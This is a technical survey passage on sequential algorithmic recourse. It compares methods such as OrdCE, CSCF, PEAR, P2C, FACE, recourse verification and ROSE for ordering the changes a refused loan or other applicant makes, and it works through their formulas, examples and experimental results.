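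The results for this dataset are odd in another way. The percentile-based method recommended raising income by 5 without an order, but raising skill by 1 and income by 6 with one. The increase in skill would by itself have raised income by 6, so if the target had stayed at 5, the formula would have added a penalty for bringing income back down. A target of 6 avoids that penalty, which is probably why OrdCE returned it. In practice, an applicant with more income than the lender requires would not need to reduce it.

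#### The search

The number of possible sequences grows quickly. With 23 attributes, an applicant can choose four to change in 8,855 ways and make each set of changes in 24 orders, which gives 212,520 sequences. This count does not include the choice of how large each change should be.

Kanamori and colleagues turn the search into a mixed-integer linear optimisation problem, in which the cost and constraints are linear but some variables must be whole numbers. Each combination of attribute, amount and step has a yes-or-no variable, for example "raise income by 6 at step 2". Constraints allow at most one attribute to change per step and each attribute to change at most once. Further constraints reproduce the calculation of how much change remains to be made after each step.

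The lender's model also has to fit this form. A linear model already does. For a set of decision trees, the researchers add variables that record which branch the applicant ends up in, and for a neural network, variables that record which units are active. Given enough time, a commercial solver then finds the best solution and proves that no better one exists. Users can add their own constraints, including preconditions. Ordering the changes multiplies the number of variables by the number of steps, so the researchers advise using few steps.

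#### Partially ordered recommendations

A complete order can be stricter than necessary. Suppose the changes are education, working hours and job skill. Education affects skill, and hours have no causal link to either. The applicant only has to put education before skill, and the three of the six possible orders that do this have the same cost.

OrdCE finds this freedom after it has chosen an order. It draws an arrow from each step to every later step, then deletes the arrows between steps whose attributes don't affect each other. Finally, it removes arrows that the remaining ones already imply. The resulting partially ordered recommendation shows the applicant which steps have to wait for others and which can come at any point.

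The arrows in this diagram can point in the opposite direction to those in the causal graph. In the earlier example, health comes before hours because hours affect health.

The zeros in *M* determine how much freedom remains in ordering the steps. Even an estimated effect of 0.001 fixes the order of two steps, although reversing them would hardly change the cost. A lender would probably want to treat such small effects as zero before giving an applicant the list.

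### How much the joint search saves

Kanamori and colleagues tested OrdCE on four datasets: home equity credit records from the scoring company FICO, German credit, wine quality and diabetes. For each, they trained a logistic regression, a random forest of 100 trees and a neural network with 200 hidden units. They allowed at most four changes and set γ to 1.

OrdCE was compared with a greedy method that picks the changes by distance cost alone, then orders them by repeatedly taking the remaining change that needs the least further work. The table gives the average total of distance and ordering costs under the percentile-based measure, with the greedy method first and OrdCE second.

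| Dataset | Logistic regression | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| FICO | 3.96 → 3.27 | 3.26 → 3.22 | 3.35 → 1.57 |
| German credit | 4.90 → 4.81 | 3.23 → 3.20 | 5.38 → 5.03 |
| Wine quality | 1.78 → 1.57 | 0.90 → 0.88 | 0.97 → 0.76 |
| Diabetes | 2.91 → 2.47 | 2.30 → 2.26 | 1.12 → 0.67 |

The largest reduction in the table is for the neural network on the FICO data, where OrdCE cut the total cost by more than half. Its changes had a higher distance cost, about 0.73 instead of 0.30, but a much lower ordering cost, 0.84 instead of 3.05. A method that fixed the changes before choosing their order could not have traded one cost against the other.

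Most of the other savings were much smaller. The researchers repeated the 12 comparisons with a second distance measure, which accounts for correlations between attributes. Across all 24 comparisons, half of the savings were below 7%. A third measure, which scales each change by how much the attribute typically varies, gave more extreme results. The total for the random forest on German credit fell from 6.70 to 1.94, but the total for logistic regression on the diabetes data did not fall.

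The researchers compared the two methods on the same quantity that OrdCE minimises, so OrdCE could hardly have done worse unless its search ran out of time. The experiments still show how much a simpler procedure loses by choosing the order last. Whether people would find OrdCE's plans easier depends on whether the formula matches their effort, and the researchers left experiments with users for later.

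In one case from the diabetes data, both methods recommended the same reductions in body mass index, skinfold thickness, glucose and insulin, so only the order differed. The greedy method listed them in that order and OrdCE listed them in reverse, which lowered the ordering cost from 0.825 to 0.528. The distance cost was 0.716 for both.

The order in this case is also hard to act on, because skinfold thickness and body mass index are both measurements that respond to things like diet and exercise. Nobody reduces one and then, as a separate step, the other. A patient would need to know what to do about them before an order could be useful.

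The joint search also took longer, averaging 183 seconds per person for the neural network on the FICO data, against 12.6 for the greedy method. The researchers stopped each search after 300 seconds. With the correlation-based measure on the same data, average times for the logistic regression and the random forest were 277 and 287 seconds, so many of those searches must have reached the limit without proving that their answer was the best.

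### Steps that make later steps easier

Naumann and Ntoutsi developed a method called consequence-aware sequential counterfactuals, or CSCF. It gives each action a cost of

cost = effort × discount

The effort could be measured in years of study, money or a personal rating. The discount is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the person's situation just before the action. A discount of 1 means earlier steps have not reduced the effort, and 0 means they have removed it entirely.

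In the paper's example, someone outside the United States wants to get a bachelor's degree, move to the US and become a software developer. Studying outside the US halves the effort of the degree, because tuition is cheaper. The effort of getting the job depends on two factors, one for being in the US and one for having the degree. Each factor is 0.5 if the person meets the condition and 1 if not. The method averages the two, so the job takes 75% of its full effort with one of these advantages and 50% with both.

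Naumann and Ntoutsi compare two orders that lead to the same end point. Moving, then getting the job, then getting the degree costs 27.5, while getting the degree, then moving, then getting the job costs 22.5. Both totals follow if the degree takes an effort of 5, the move 15 and the job 10. With these values, the same rules give the costs of the other four orders.

| Order | First step | Second step | Third step | Total |
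|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree, move, job | 2.5 | 15 | 5 | 22.5 |
| Degree, job, move | 2.5 | 7.5 | 15 | 25 |
| Move, degree, job | 15 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Move, job, degree | 15 | 7.5 | 5 | 27.5 |
| Job, degree, move | 10 | 2.5 | 15 | 27.5 |
| Job, move, degree | 10 | 15 | 5 | 30 |

The best order depends on the discounts. The advice to study first holds only because tuition is assumed to differ between the two countries. If tuition took full effort in both, studying before or after the move would give the same total of 25, as long as the job came last.

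With averaging, adding an item to the list of things that help with the job can also make a degree appear less useful, even if employers value it as much as before. For example, an applicant who has a degree but has not moved has a factor of 0.75. If the applicant has no work experience, adding it to the list raises the factor to (0.5 + 1 + 1)/3, or about 0.83.

In this CSCF example, the degree makes the job easier to get but the applicant still has to get it, whereas in OrdCE a new skill can produce an entire pay rise by itself. An action in CSCF can also change several attributes. For example, four years of study raise a person's age from 19 to 23. CSCF can change the same attribute more than once, which OrdCE does not allow. In another of the paper's examples, a person cuts their working hours to study and raises them again after changing jobs.

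#### A search by trial and selection

CSCF uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate plans and repeatedly combines the better ones. If there are *N* possible actions, each plan is a string of 2*N* numbers between 0 and 1. The first *N* determine which actions to take and in what order. The method leaves out any action whose number is above 0.5 and orders the rest from lowest number to highest. The other *N* numbers determine the size of each change.

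For example, if the numbers for studying, moving and changing jobs are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.4, the plan is to study and then change jobs. Any random change to the numbers therefore produces a readable plan, although the plan may break a constraint or fail to win approval.

In the tests, each search kept 500 plans and ran for 150 rounds. It compared plans by total cost, the distance between the starting and final profiles, and how often each attribute changed. It returned a set of plans, none of which was worse than another on every measure, so the applicant has a choice. The method works with any model that returns a decision. Unlike the solver behind OrdCE, a genetic algorithm cannot prove that it has found the cheapest plan.

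#### What the tests compared

Naumann and Ntoutsi tested the method on Adult Census, where the model predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, and on German Credit. They took 100 people with unfavourable predictions from each. They compared it with an earlier method by Ramakrishnan and colleagues, which builds sequences of actions subject to preconditions. The earlier method was too slow for longer plans, so they limited it to two steps. It also failed to find an acceptable plan for some people in German Credit, leaving 85 cases from that dataset.

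On Adult Census, CSCF usually found plans that took less effort. On German Credit, a version without discounts did about as well as the earlier method, perhaps slightly better. Effort was counted before any discount to keep the comparison fair, so these results do not measure how much effort a good order saves.

A second analysis, on Adult Census, did look at order. The discounts made it easier to increase capital gains after gaining more education. With them, education was the most common first step and never came after an increase in capital gains. Without them, the first steps were more evenly spread. The undiscounted effort was about the same in both versions, so a better order did not require much harder actions.

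The researchers wrote the discounts by hand, so the analysis confirms only that the search puts education early when education is set to discount later steps. It does not show that education helps with those steps, or that the discount was the right size. On German Credit, they used no discounts because they found it impractical to write a meaningful set for the available actions.

The experiments on OrdCE and CSCF used only recorded data and costs that the researchers defined, so they do not show whether people find the recommended orders easier to follow.

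### Asking people about the links

PEAR, a method introduced in *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (De Toni, Viappiani and colleagues, 2022), learns the costs from the person who will carry out the plan, instead of requiring someone to write them by hand. In each round, the person sees two to four complete plans and picks the one they prefer. PEAR uses the choice to update its estimate of what each change costs them.

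The cost of changing an attribute has two parts:

cost = *w* × size of change + sum of (link weight × present value of each cause)

In the paper's example, one attribute affects another, and the person has to raise both from 1 to 2. The weights are 1 for changing the cause, 0.5 for changing the effect and 1 for the link. Starting with the cause costs 1 + (0.5 + 2) = 3.5, while starting with the effect costs (0.5 + 1) + 1 = 2.5. The positive link weight means a higher value of the cause makes the effect harder to change. The link weight would have to be negative to represent a degree that makes a pay rise easier to get.

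In PEAR, as in CSCF, the links affect how much effort a change takes. PEAR assumes that changing one attribute leaves all the others as they are. De Toni and colleagues argue that this makes the links easier to learn. It is hard to find out whether a degree will increase someone's salary, but one can ask the person whether it would make a raise easier to get. This argument seems reasonable for things people know about, such as their free time or health. It is less convincing when the difficulty depends on employers, because an applicant may misjudge how much employers value the degree.

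Tests of PEAR used simulated people with randomly generated preferences, based on Adult Census and a consumer credit dataset. CSCF and the other competing methods used the same type of cost function, but with average weights instead of each person's own. After ten questions, PEAR found a successful plan for all or nearly all people in Adult Census and 89% in the credit data. CSCF found one for 78% and 57%, respectively.

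The gap was wider for people with scores in the lowest quarter, who usually need more steps. PEAR succeeded for 99% of them in Adult Census and 58% in the credit data, compared with 25% and 13% for CSCF. When CSCF did find plans, they were often short and fairly low in cost. But its average costs cover only the people it found plans for, who were probably the easier cases.

In another test, to see how much the links matter, the researchers deleted some or all of the links between costs before running PEAR, while the simulated people's true costs still included them. With no links left, the average cost of the plans rose by about 18% in Adult Census and 6% in the credit data, though these differences are uncertain because costs varied so much between runs. PEAR still gave useful plans without any of the links, which suggests that much of its advantage came from learning how hard each person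 found each change.

### From the cheapest order to an allowed order

Much recent work, including *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* and the paper by Li and colleagues, still returns changes without an order. *P2C* (Dasgupta, Halim and colleagues, 2025) produces a sequence, but it first looks for the cheapest target and then for an allowed path to it.

P2C ("path to counterfactuals") describes the lender's decisions and the causal links between attributes as if-then rules, such as "if a person has no debt, their credit score is at least 620". It learns the decision rules by imitating the lender's model. The causal rules can come from experts, or from data if experts check that they reflect real causes. Unlike a causal graph, these rules can include loops, as when debt lowers a credit score and the low score leads to more debt.

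P2C first goes through the profiles that satisfy the causal rules and would win approval, and picks the one with the lowest cost. As in the search for minimal interventions, the cost includes only changes the person makes directly. *MC3G* (Dasgupta, Halim and colleagues, 2025) describes a related method that calculates cost the same way. P2C then searches for a sequence of actions that leads to the chosen profile, going back to try another action when it reaches a dead end. An earlier paper on the same approach, *Generating Causally Compliant Counterfactual Explanations using ASP* (2025), explains that this differs from ordinary planning because the moves are not independent, since one can bring about part of another.

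Dasgupta and colleagues compared P2C with an older method, C3G, that uses the same causal rules but counts every change towards the cost. On Adult Census, the average cost of the 20 nearest options fell from 1.30 to 0.91. On German Credit, it fell from 3.34 to 2.34, and the number of changes that counted towards the cost fell from four to three. The costs of the nearest and furthest German options also fell by 1 each. We would expect these German Credit results if both methods had picked the same profiles and P2C had left one automatic change out of the cost. If so, P2C calculates the cost more accurately, but the applicant would have just as much to do. On a car dataset for which the researchers had no causal rules, the two methods gave identical results.

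The cost in P2C depends only on where the person starts and finishes and on which changes are automatic. Two allowed paths to the same profile therefore have the same cost, even if one is much harder in practice.

The order of changes could matter in the paper's loan example. John has $40,000 in the bank, a debt of $5,000 and a credit score of 599. The lender requires a balance of at least $60,000 and a score of at least 620. P2C recommends that he increase his balance to $60,000 and clear his debt, which will raise his score to 620. The rules in the example allow these actions in either order. But if John raises his balance to $60,000 and then pays the debt from the same account, his balance falls to $55,000 and the lender refuses him again. If he pays the debt first, his balance falls to $35,000, and he meets both requirements once he has raised it to $60,000.

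## Changes that require other changes first or cannot be combined

John can pay his debt and build up his balance in either order, though only one order gets him the loan. Other recommendations contain steps that a person cannot take in the order given, or at all.

A step may be impossible until its precondition is met. A hospital that hires only registered nurses will turn away an applicant who has not yet registered, however hard they try. Registering first solves the problem, provided the applicant can meet the requirements for registration.

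Two changes may each be possible but not together. A loan applicant who works 40 hours a week could study full-time or increase their hours to 55, but could hardly do both at once. If the lender's model uses qualifications and current working hours, the applicant can finish a degree first and then work longer hours, although this may delay the loan by years. No order of changes can produce a profile that contradicts itself, such as one with no job and a 40-hour working week.

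A plan can also fail partway through. Suppose an applicant has $2,000 in savings and spends everything they earn. A $3,000 course would qualify them for a job that lets them save $6,000 in a year. By the end of the plan, they would have a certificate, a higher income and $5,000 in savings, which the lender would accept. But the course costs $1,000 more than they have, and they cannot get the job without the certificate. Unless someone lends them $1,000, they cannot follow the plan in any order.

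To detect all of these problems, a method has to check the person's situation before each action, the final combination of attributes, and every situation in between.

### Searching for a sequence that meets every precondition

Ramakrishnan, Lee and Albarghouthi (2019), in *Synthesizing Action Sequences for Modifying Model Decisions*, made preconditions part of the optimisation problem. An expert first lists the available actions. Each has a cost, a precondition and usually an amount, such as the number of dollars to save. One action can change several attributes. The problem is then:

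minimise cost₁(*x*₀, *r*₁) + cost₂(*x*₁, *r*₂) + … + cost<sub>k</sub>(*x*<sub>k−1</sub>, *r*<sub>k</sub>), subject to *h*(*x*<sub>k</sub>) = +1 and every action's precondition holding when its turn comes

Here *x*₀ is the person's current profile, *x*₁ is the profile after the first action, and *r*₁ is the amount of that action. As in CSCF, the cost of each action can depend on the profile just before it.

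Preconditions can also restrict the result of an action. For example, they can stop a credit score from rising above the top of the scale. An expert could similarly require that savings never fall below zero, and the method would then reject the $3,000 course. But the expert would have to think of this rule and attach it to every action that costs money. The formula also does not track time, so the expert would have to add several months' rent to the price of a course that leaves no time for paid work.

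#### How the search works

The method combines a search over sequences of actions with a search over amounts. The search over sequences starts with an empty plan. In each round, it adds one action to the end of a plan it has already tried.

For each new plan, the second search looks for suitable amounts. It calculates how a small change in each amount would affect the cost and the model's score, adjusts the amounts slightly, and repeats this up to 10,000 times. Ramakrishnan and colleagues adapted this search from a technique for fooling image classifiers with small changes to pixels. The search requires a model whose score changes smoothly, such as a neural network.

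Small adjustments cannot work with a condition that is simply true or false, so the method replaces each precondition with a penalty. For a requirement that *x* must exceed a limit *c*, it is:

penalty = τ*e*<sup>−τ(*x* − *c*)</sup>, with τ = 1000 ÷ (range of the attribute)

If the attribute has a range of 100 points, τ is 10. The penalty is then 10 at the limit, about 0.0005 one point inside it, and about 220,000 one point outside it. A similar penalty replaces the requirement that the model approve the final profile.

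The penalties guide the search, but when it stops, the method discards every plan that breaks a precondition or does not lead to approval. It then returns the remaining plan with the lowest cost.

The result may still not be the least demanding plan. Even some quite limited planning problems with numerical quantities are undecidable, so no algorithm can solve every case. The search over amounts can also settle on values that are better than all nearby ones but worse than some further away. For the same reasons, a failed search does not prove that the person has no recourse.

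#### What the tests covered

Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested the method on neural networks trained on German credit records, the Adult income data and mortgages from the US housing finance company Fannie Mae. They took 100 people with unfavourable predictions from each dataset and considered plans of up to four actions. The method found a plan for all 100 people in the German data, 90 in the Adult data and 62 in the mortgage data. The researchers suggested that it succeeded less often on the mortgage data because that network had more layers.

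The seven actions available in the German data can form 2,800 sequences of one to four actions, counting those that repeat an action. Trying them all would take almost 12 hours per person at the reported 15 seconds or so each, so the researchers ran many searches in parallel. Trying short plans first worked well if the best plan had one or two actions. If the best plan was longer, it was faster to extend the plans that already scored well, or to add the actions that most affected the model's score.

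One plan for a mortgage applicant was to raise their credit score by 17 points, shorten the loan by 43 months and increase the interest rate by 0.621. Lenders normally set the interest rate, so it is unclear how the applicant would increase it.

The preconditions in these tests were mostly simple. Many were limits on a range, such as working fewer than 90 hours a week. Others stopped people from doing something they had already done, such as finding a guarantor. In the German data, one action could enable another. Adjusting the loan period required a loan of more than 1,000, so someone asking for less would first have to increase the amount. In the Adult data, increasing capital gains and recording a capital loss ruled each other out, because each required the person to have none of the other. The mortgage actions had only range limits. The results show that the method can find plans with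 several steps, but they give little evidence of how it would handle a long chain of prerequisites.

#### Planning with rules

*Generating Causally Compliant Counterfactual Explanations using ASP* presents a method that searches for a path between two situations under logical rules, trying short paths first and lengthening them until one works. In the paper's example from the Adult dataset, an unmarried man becomes a husband, and a causal rule then changes his marital status to married. Between these two changes, he is a husband who has never married. This state exists only in the calculation, so a method that checks whether a person can get through each intermediate state would have to skip states like it.

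The paper's example paths took between one and about three seconds to find, but the paper still lists computing time as a limitation. Researchers have also used other planning tools, including Markov decision processes, which *Perfect Counterfactuals in Imperfect Worlds* (2024) mentions as one way to generate sequences of steps.

### Following the profiles of other people

An expert may not know all the preconditions or have time to write them down. Path methods instead look for a route through the profiles of people in the training data. *FACE* (Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues, 2019) starts from the problem that a low-skilled mortgage applicant may find it hard to double their salary without first gaining skills.

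FACE ("feasible and actionable counterfactual explanations") turns the dataset into a network. Each person's profile is a point, and FACE links points that are close together. In the version used in the paper's experiments, the length of a link is:

length = −log(density halfway along the link) × distance between the profiles

Links are shorter through regions where many people have similar profiles, because the density there is high. For example, a link of distance 2 through a region with a density of 0.01 has a length of about 9.2, while a detour of distance 3 through a region with a density of 0.2 has a length of about 4.8, so FACE would select the detour.

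FACE then finds the shortest route from the refused person to a profile that lies in a dense enough region and that the model approves with enough confidence. Users can forbid links, so someone unwilling to divorce can remove every link that involves a divorce. An applicant could also exclude profiles with no savings, if the data include savings.

Poyiadzi and colleagues tested FACE on artificial data with two attributes and on images of handwritten digits, where it turned a zero into an eight through a series of intermediate images. They left tests on data that change over time and comparisons with real changes for later work.

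#### Whether a chain of people shows what one person can do

FACE's central assumption is that a target is achievable if a chain of existing profiles leads to it. *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025), which extends FACE, calls this a hypothesis. The chain is some evidence that each situation along it is possible, because a real person has been in that situation. But someone with no savings may have got by with help from family, which the data do not show and others may not have.

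The chain is much weaker evidence that anyone can move from one profile to the next, because each profile usually belongs to a different person at a single moment. A dataset may contain people at every income from $20,000 to $100,000 even if none of them has ever moved far up that range. Distance and density are also the same in both directions, so losing a degree looks as easy as gaining one unless a user forbids the loss.

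A dataset of this kind can also make a common route look rare. Suppose everyone in a trade takes a two-month course once every ten years. At any moment, about 1 in 60 of them will be on the course. FACE would treat this stage as hard to pass through, even though everyone in the trade passes through it.

Several attributes may change between one profile and the next, so a chain of profiles is not quite a list of actions. When De Toni and colleagues compared their method with FACE, they took only FACE's final profile and applied the changes in a random order.

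Records that follow the same people over time would be better evidence, but they may not show steps taken in both orders. A researcher comparing people who took a course before changing jobs with people who did the reverse needs enough of each. *Order-Sensitive Sequential Interventions on Ideal Lattices* (2026) examined real records of sequences and found that they covered end points more widely than both orders of the same steps. A dataset can therefore include many people who reached the target and still give no basis for choosing an order.

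#### Local paths

*Counterfactual Explanations via Locally-guided Sequential Algorithmic Recourse* (Small, Clark and colleagues, 2023) criticised FACE for leaving out people with unusual profiles. If nobody in the data is close enough to someone, FACE cannot link them to the network, so it offers them no route. FACE also needs access to the whole dataset, which may compromise other people's privacy.

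Their method, LocalFACE, works in three stages:

1. It moves through the person's nearest neighbours towards higher model scores until it reaches an acceptable profile.
2. It builds a small network of profiles between the starting point and that target.
3. It finds the shortest route through this network.

LocalFACE drops the limit on the distance between linked profiles and instead requires enough people to have profiles along the line between them. One version multiplies the distance by the average density of profiles along that line. As printed, this formula would favour the less crowded of the permitted links, the opposite of what FACE does.

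Small and colleagues applied LocalFACE to a model that predicts whether patients are ready to leave intensive care. The method found a path for each of the 2,806 patients in the test set, in less than half a second on average. But a path could pass through the profiles of patients up to about 25 years older or younger, so finding one does not show that the patient could make every change along it.

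In one case, a consultant had successfully discharged a patient whom the model classified as not ready. In the suggested path, the patient came off mechanical ventilation, briefly had the breathing tube put back at the sixth step, and had the time already spent in intensive care shortened. Small and colleagues accepted that nobody can shorten a past stay, but thought the suggestion might help a clinician reflect on the case. Patients often do need the tube again, as they noted, but a doctor would not plan reintubation as a step towards discharge. The researchers intended to compare such paths with those that patients had actually taken.

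#### Choices that close off other routes

Sokol, Small and Xuan (2023), in *Navigating Explanatory Multiverse Through Counterfactual Path Geometry*, consider routes that a person cannot combine. In their loan example, an applicant cannot both get a full-time job and pursue higher education. "Loss of opportunity" is their term for the drop in the share of acceptable targets that a person can reach without retracing their steps. If an applicant could reach ten targets before taking a job and four afterwards, the loss would be 60%.

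This measure gives a reason to start with steps that several routes share. Saving money, for example, might help whether the applicant later chooses the job or the degree. If one route then becomes impossible, the applicant can switch to the other without wasting the first step. A search for the single plan that takes the least effort ignores this advantage, because it judges each plan only by the effort that plan requires.

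### Proving that no permitted change works

The methods described so far search for a plan, but when most of them fail to find one, they cannot show whether one exists. *Prediction without Preclusion* (Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem with recourse verification, which aims to establish whether any permitted change would lead to approval, not to recommend the easiest one.

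In one example, a model uses two yes-or-no attributes: whether someone has applied before and whether they are at least 60. Both can change only from no to yes. Of the 150 people in the data, 42 have both attributes, and 27 of those failed to repay a loan while 15 repaid. The most accurate model refuses all 42, and none of them can change either attribute to get approved.

#### Joint constraints and reachable sets

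The procedure starts with rules about which changes are possible. Some apply to a single attribute, such as a rule that a person cannot lose a doctorate. Others are joint constraints, which link several attributes. For example, a person without a job must have zero working hours. If *employed* is 1 for someone with a job and 0 for someone without, one can write this as:

weekly working hours ≤ 168 × *employed*

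An unemployed applicant cannot raise their working hours to 40 without changing their employment status. Someone who adds two years to their account history must also become two years older.

A solver then lists the reachable set. It repeatedly finds the smallest permitted change, adds the resulting profile to the list and excludes that change from the search, until no permitted changes remain. To save time, the method lists groups of attributes separately when no constraint links them. If one group has 20 combinations and another has 30, it lists 50 combinations instead of 600.

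Finally, the method runs the lender's model on each profile in the list, with three possible results:

- If the model approves at least one profile, the person has recourse.
- If the model refuses every profile and the list is complete, the person has no recourse.
- If the model refuses every profile but the list is incomplete, the method gives no verdict.

The list of profiles an applicant could reach does not depend on the lender's model, so an auditor can reuse it to test other models. In some cases, the auditor can show that an applicant has recourse without running the model. Suppose the data contain 100 people who repaid their loans, and a refused applicant could reach the profiles of eight of them. Any model that wrongly refuses fewer than eight of the 100 must approve at least one of those profiles, so the applicant has recourse.

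#### How often people had no recourse

Kothari and colleagues tested three types of model on three consumer finance datasets. The table shows the percentage of refused people who had no recourse.

| Dataset | Logistic regression | Boosted trees | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| FICO home equity | 22.2 | 22.3 | 31.3 |
| German credit | 7.4 | 7.1 | 28.6 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 15.6 | 16.5 | 0.2 |

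On the FICO data, the boosted trees and the random forest were about equally accurate, but the random forest left more refused people without recourse. A lender could therefore leave fewer people without recourse by choosing the boosted trees, with little or no loss of accuracy.

The researchers also checked two existing methods. The linear method of Ustun and colleagues recommended impossible changes to 41.1% of refused people in the FICO data, 40.7% in Give Me Some Credit and 2.2% in the German data. DiCE, a widely used method for generating counterfactual explanations, did so for 16.6% to 57.7%. Both methods can enforce simple limits on individual attributes, so the errors came from violating joint constraints. When the researchers applied only simple constraints to the FICO data, about 99% of refused people appeared to have recourse under logistic regression, but only 77.8% did once the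 joint constraints were included.

These percentages depend on which changes are permitted. Kothari and colleagues used only constraints that apply to everyone. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* adds personal limits to causal recourse, which would leave more people without options. But the German test did not let applicants change the amount or length of the loan. Ramakrishnan and colleagues did, and found a plan for everyone they tested. Their models were also different, but the contrast shows that an auditor has to decide whether asking for a smaller loan counts as recourse.

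#### End points and routes

Recourse verification checks only end points. Kothari and colleagues build the reachable set from single sums *x* + *a*, where *x* is the present profile and *a* is the total change, so the method doesn't represent the steps in between. An analyst can add a table of which values a person can reach from which others, but this table also links only starting and final values.

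This matters more for a positive result than for a negative one. If the reachable set includes every profile that several steps could achieve together, and the model rejects them all, no sequence can succeed. But if the model approves a profile in the set, the person may still be unable to reach it. For the applicant with $2,000, the set could include an approved profile with a certificate, a better job and $5,000 in savings. The method would then report recourse, even though the applicant cannot pay for the course.

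*From Student Risk Prediction to SC2R* (2026) describes a system for advising students that selects extra study activities, then checks each plan against rules about what is meaningful and tests the prediction for the student's final state. Kothari and colleagues warn that generating plans first and filtering them afterwards, as this system does, can miss workable options unless the first stage generates every possibility.

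#### Later work on verification

Checking only the people in a dataset can miss future applicants who have no recourse. *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions* (Lawless, Weng and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for linear models that covers every possible person in a group, such as everyone of a certain age and gender. It proves that a group has no recourse by combining the constraints and the approval condition to reach a contradiction. On the FICO data, checking the training records suggested that everyone had recourse in 91.6% of the groups, but the new method found that this was true of only 54.2%.

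Lawless and colleagues also audited a risk score for criminal sentencing in Pennsylvania, without access to the data behind it. They found two groups, defined by age and gender, whose members could never receive a low-risk rating, even if all their other attributes could change. Cheon, Stewart and colleagues (2025), in *Responsiveness Verification*, note that the score predicts reoffending for every male defendant under 21, whatever his criminal history.

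Cheon and colleagues extended verification to continuous attributes and uncertain knock-on effects by testing a random sample of permitted changes. If none of the sampled changes succeeds, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than a chosen share τ of them would. The sample size *n* must satisfy:

*n* > log(0.05) ÷ log(1 − τ)

For τ = 1%, this requires 299 samples. In data on 29,400 people released from prison in New York State, 17.3% of those whom the model predicted would be rearrested had a fixed prediction by this standard. The test allowed their criminal history to be cleared, which is impossible in practice, to check whether the prediction would change. It mostly did not, because the model relied heavily on age at release and a record of drug abuse.

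A person needs only one plan that works, so they may have recourse even if 999 out of 1,000 random changes fail. The share of changes that succeed depends on which changes the auditor includes. In a test on detecting automated Twitter accounts, Cheon and colleagues selected a model using simplified joint constraints, under which no account seemed able to escape detection easily. Under the exact constraints, 57.1% could. The simplified version probably included many impossible changes, which made the successful ones look rarer. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) applies a similar measure to one attribute at a time, together with any attributes that constraints tie to it.

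These later methods also test end points. To check the route too, one could build the reachable set one step at a time. The search would start from the person's current profile, add each profile that one permitted action leads to, remove any that would not be feasible for the person, and continue from the rest. For the applicant with $2,000, it would remove the profile with −$1,000 in savings and go no further. If the permitted actions included a $1,000 loan from family, it would find the rest of the route.

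Such a search could become very large. It would also need information that the lender's model may not use, such as the applicant's monthly rent.

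## Errors, unfinished steps and delay while changes are made

Even a plan that is feasible at every step may not go as intended. Someone who sets out to save $5,000 may save only $4,600, stop halfway and reapply, or reach the full amount two years later, when their other circumstances have changed. Most of the methods described so far assume that people make every change exactly and without delay.

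### Errors that build up

Earlier methods that allow for inexact changes add a single random error, of the same size for every plan, to the final profile. They therefore treat a salary rise of $50,000 as no more uncertain than one of $500. *Perfect Counterfactuals in Imperfect Worlds* presents ROSE (short for "robust sequential"), a method that adds an error after every step, so the next step starts from the profile the person has actually reached.

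In ROSE, the variance of the error, a measure of its spread, grows in proportion to the size of the step:

variance = σ² × (size of the step ÷ *u*)

Here σ² is the variance for a step of standard size *u*. Each attribute has a scale from 0 to 1, and in the tests *u* was 0.025 and σ² was 0.0005. A change of half the scale therefore has a variance of 0.01, or a typical error of 0.1. Errors can also affect attributes the person did not try to change.

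Some errors are more likely than others. To reflect this, ROSE multiplies a bell curve centred on the intended profile by the density of people in the data, so simulated people tend to end up with common combinations of attributes.

#### Why the order affects the outcome

The order of the steps matters because the errors depend on the density as well as the bell curve. Each order takes the person through different intermediate profiles, and the common combinations near those profiles differ. If the errors followed only the bell curve, order would make no difference, because their variances would add up to the same total in any sequence.

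An invented example shows the effect. Suppose income and savings have a correlation of 0.8, and an applicant who is average on both tries to raise each by one standard deviation. Each step has a variance of 0.05, and the data follow a bell curve. The average results are:

| Order | Rise in income | Rise in savings |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.88 | 1.04 |
| Savings first | 1.04 | 0.88 |

The applicant tends to lose part of whichever change comes first. After raising income, for instance, they have a high income and average savings, which is an unusual combination. Similar but more common combinations have a lower income or higher savings. If the lender counts income twice as heavily as savings, the applicant's score rises on average by 2.80 with income first and 2.96 with savings first.

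In the example, when the applicant increases their savings first, their income also rises slightly at that step, although saving does not raise pay. Like DEAR, ROSE relies on patterns in the data instead of a causal graph, so the order it favours may be wrong.

#### How ROSE finds a plan

ROSE treats recourse as a Markov decision process, a model of step-by-step choices in which the next situation depends only on the present one and the action taken. Here the situation is the person's profile, and each action changes one attribute.

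ROSE learns by trial and error from simulated plans. A plan receives a large reward if the model approves the resulting profile and the invalidation rate is below 25%, and lower rates bring larger rewards. Otherwise, it receives a small reward equal to the model's estimated probability of approval, which guides the search toward plans that are more likely to be approved. Later rewards count slightly less, which favors shorter plans. Training takes up to an hour per dataset, after which ROSE produces a plan for a new person in less than a second.

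Training produces a policy, which gives an action for any profile the person might reach. A lender could therefore update the advice after each step to correct for earlier errors. In the tests, however, each simulated person followed the original list to the end.

#### What the tests show about order

The researchers tested ROSE on people who had been refused in three datasets: 257 in German Credit, 200 in Adult and 104 in COMPAS, which contains records of criminal defendants. They compared it with seven other methods. The most similar is FASTAR, which also learns sequences of changes by trial and error but assumes that people carry them out exactly. When a method didn't order its changes, the researchers applied them in random order.

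The table shows results for German Credit. The overall success rate is the share of people who received valid advice multiplied by the share of attempts that remained valid despite the accumulated errors. This assumes that the invalidation rates include only people who received valid advice.

| Method | Received valid advice | Invalidation rate | Overall success | Attributes changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
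| FASTAR | 93% | 0.51 | 46% | 1.65 |
| DiCE | 100% | 0.32 | 68% | 7.78 |
| CROCO | 49% | 0.25 | 37% | 20 |
| ROSE, trained on a single error | 82% | 0.28 | 59% | 1.86 |
| ROSE, trained on accumulated errors | 71% | 0.23 | 55% | 1.95 |

The version of ROSE trained on accumulated errors gave advice to fewer people than FASTAR, but the advice was more reliable, and its overall success rate was somewhat higher. DiCE had a higher success rate than either, but its plans changed about eight attributes and required about twice as much total change. A lender would have to judge whether the higher success rate justified the extra work.

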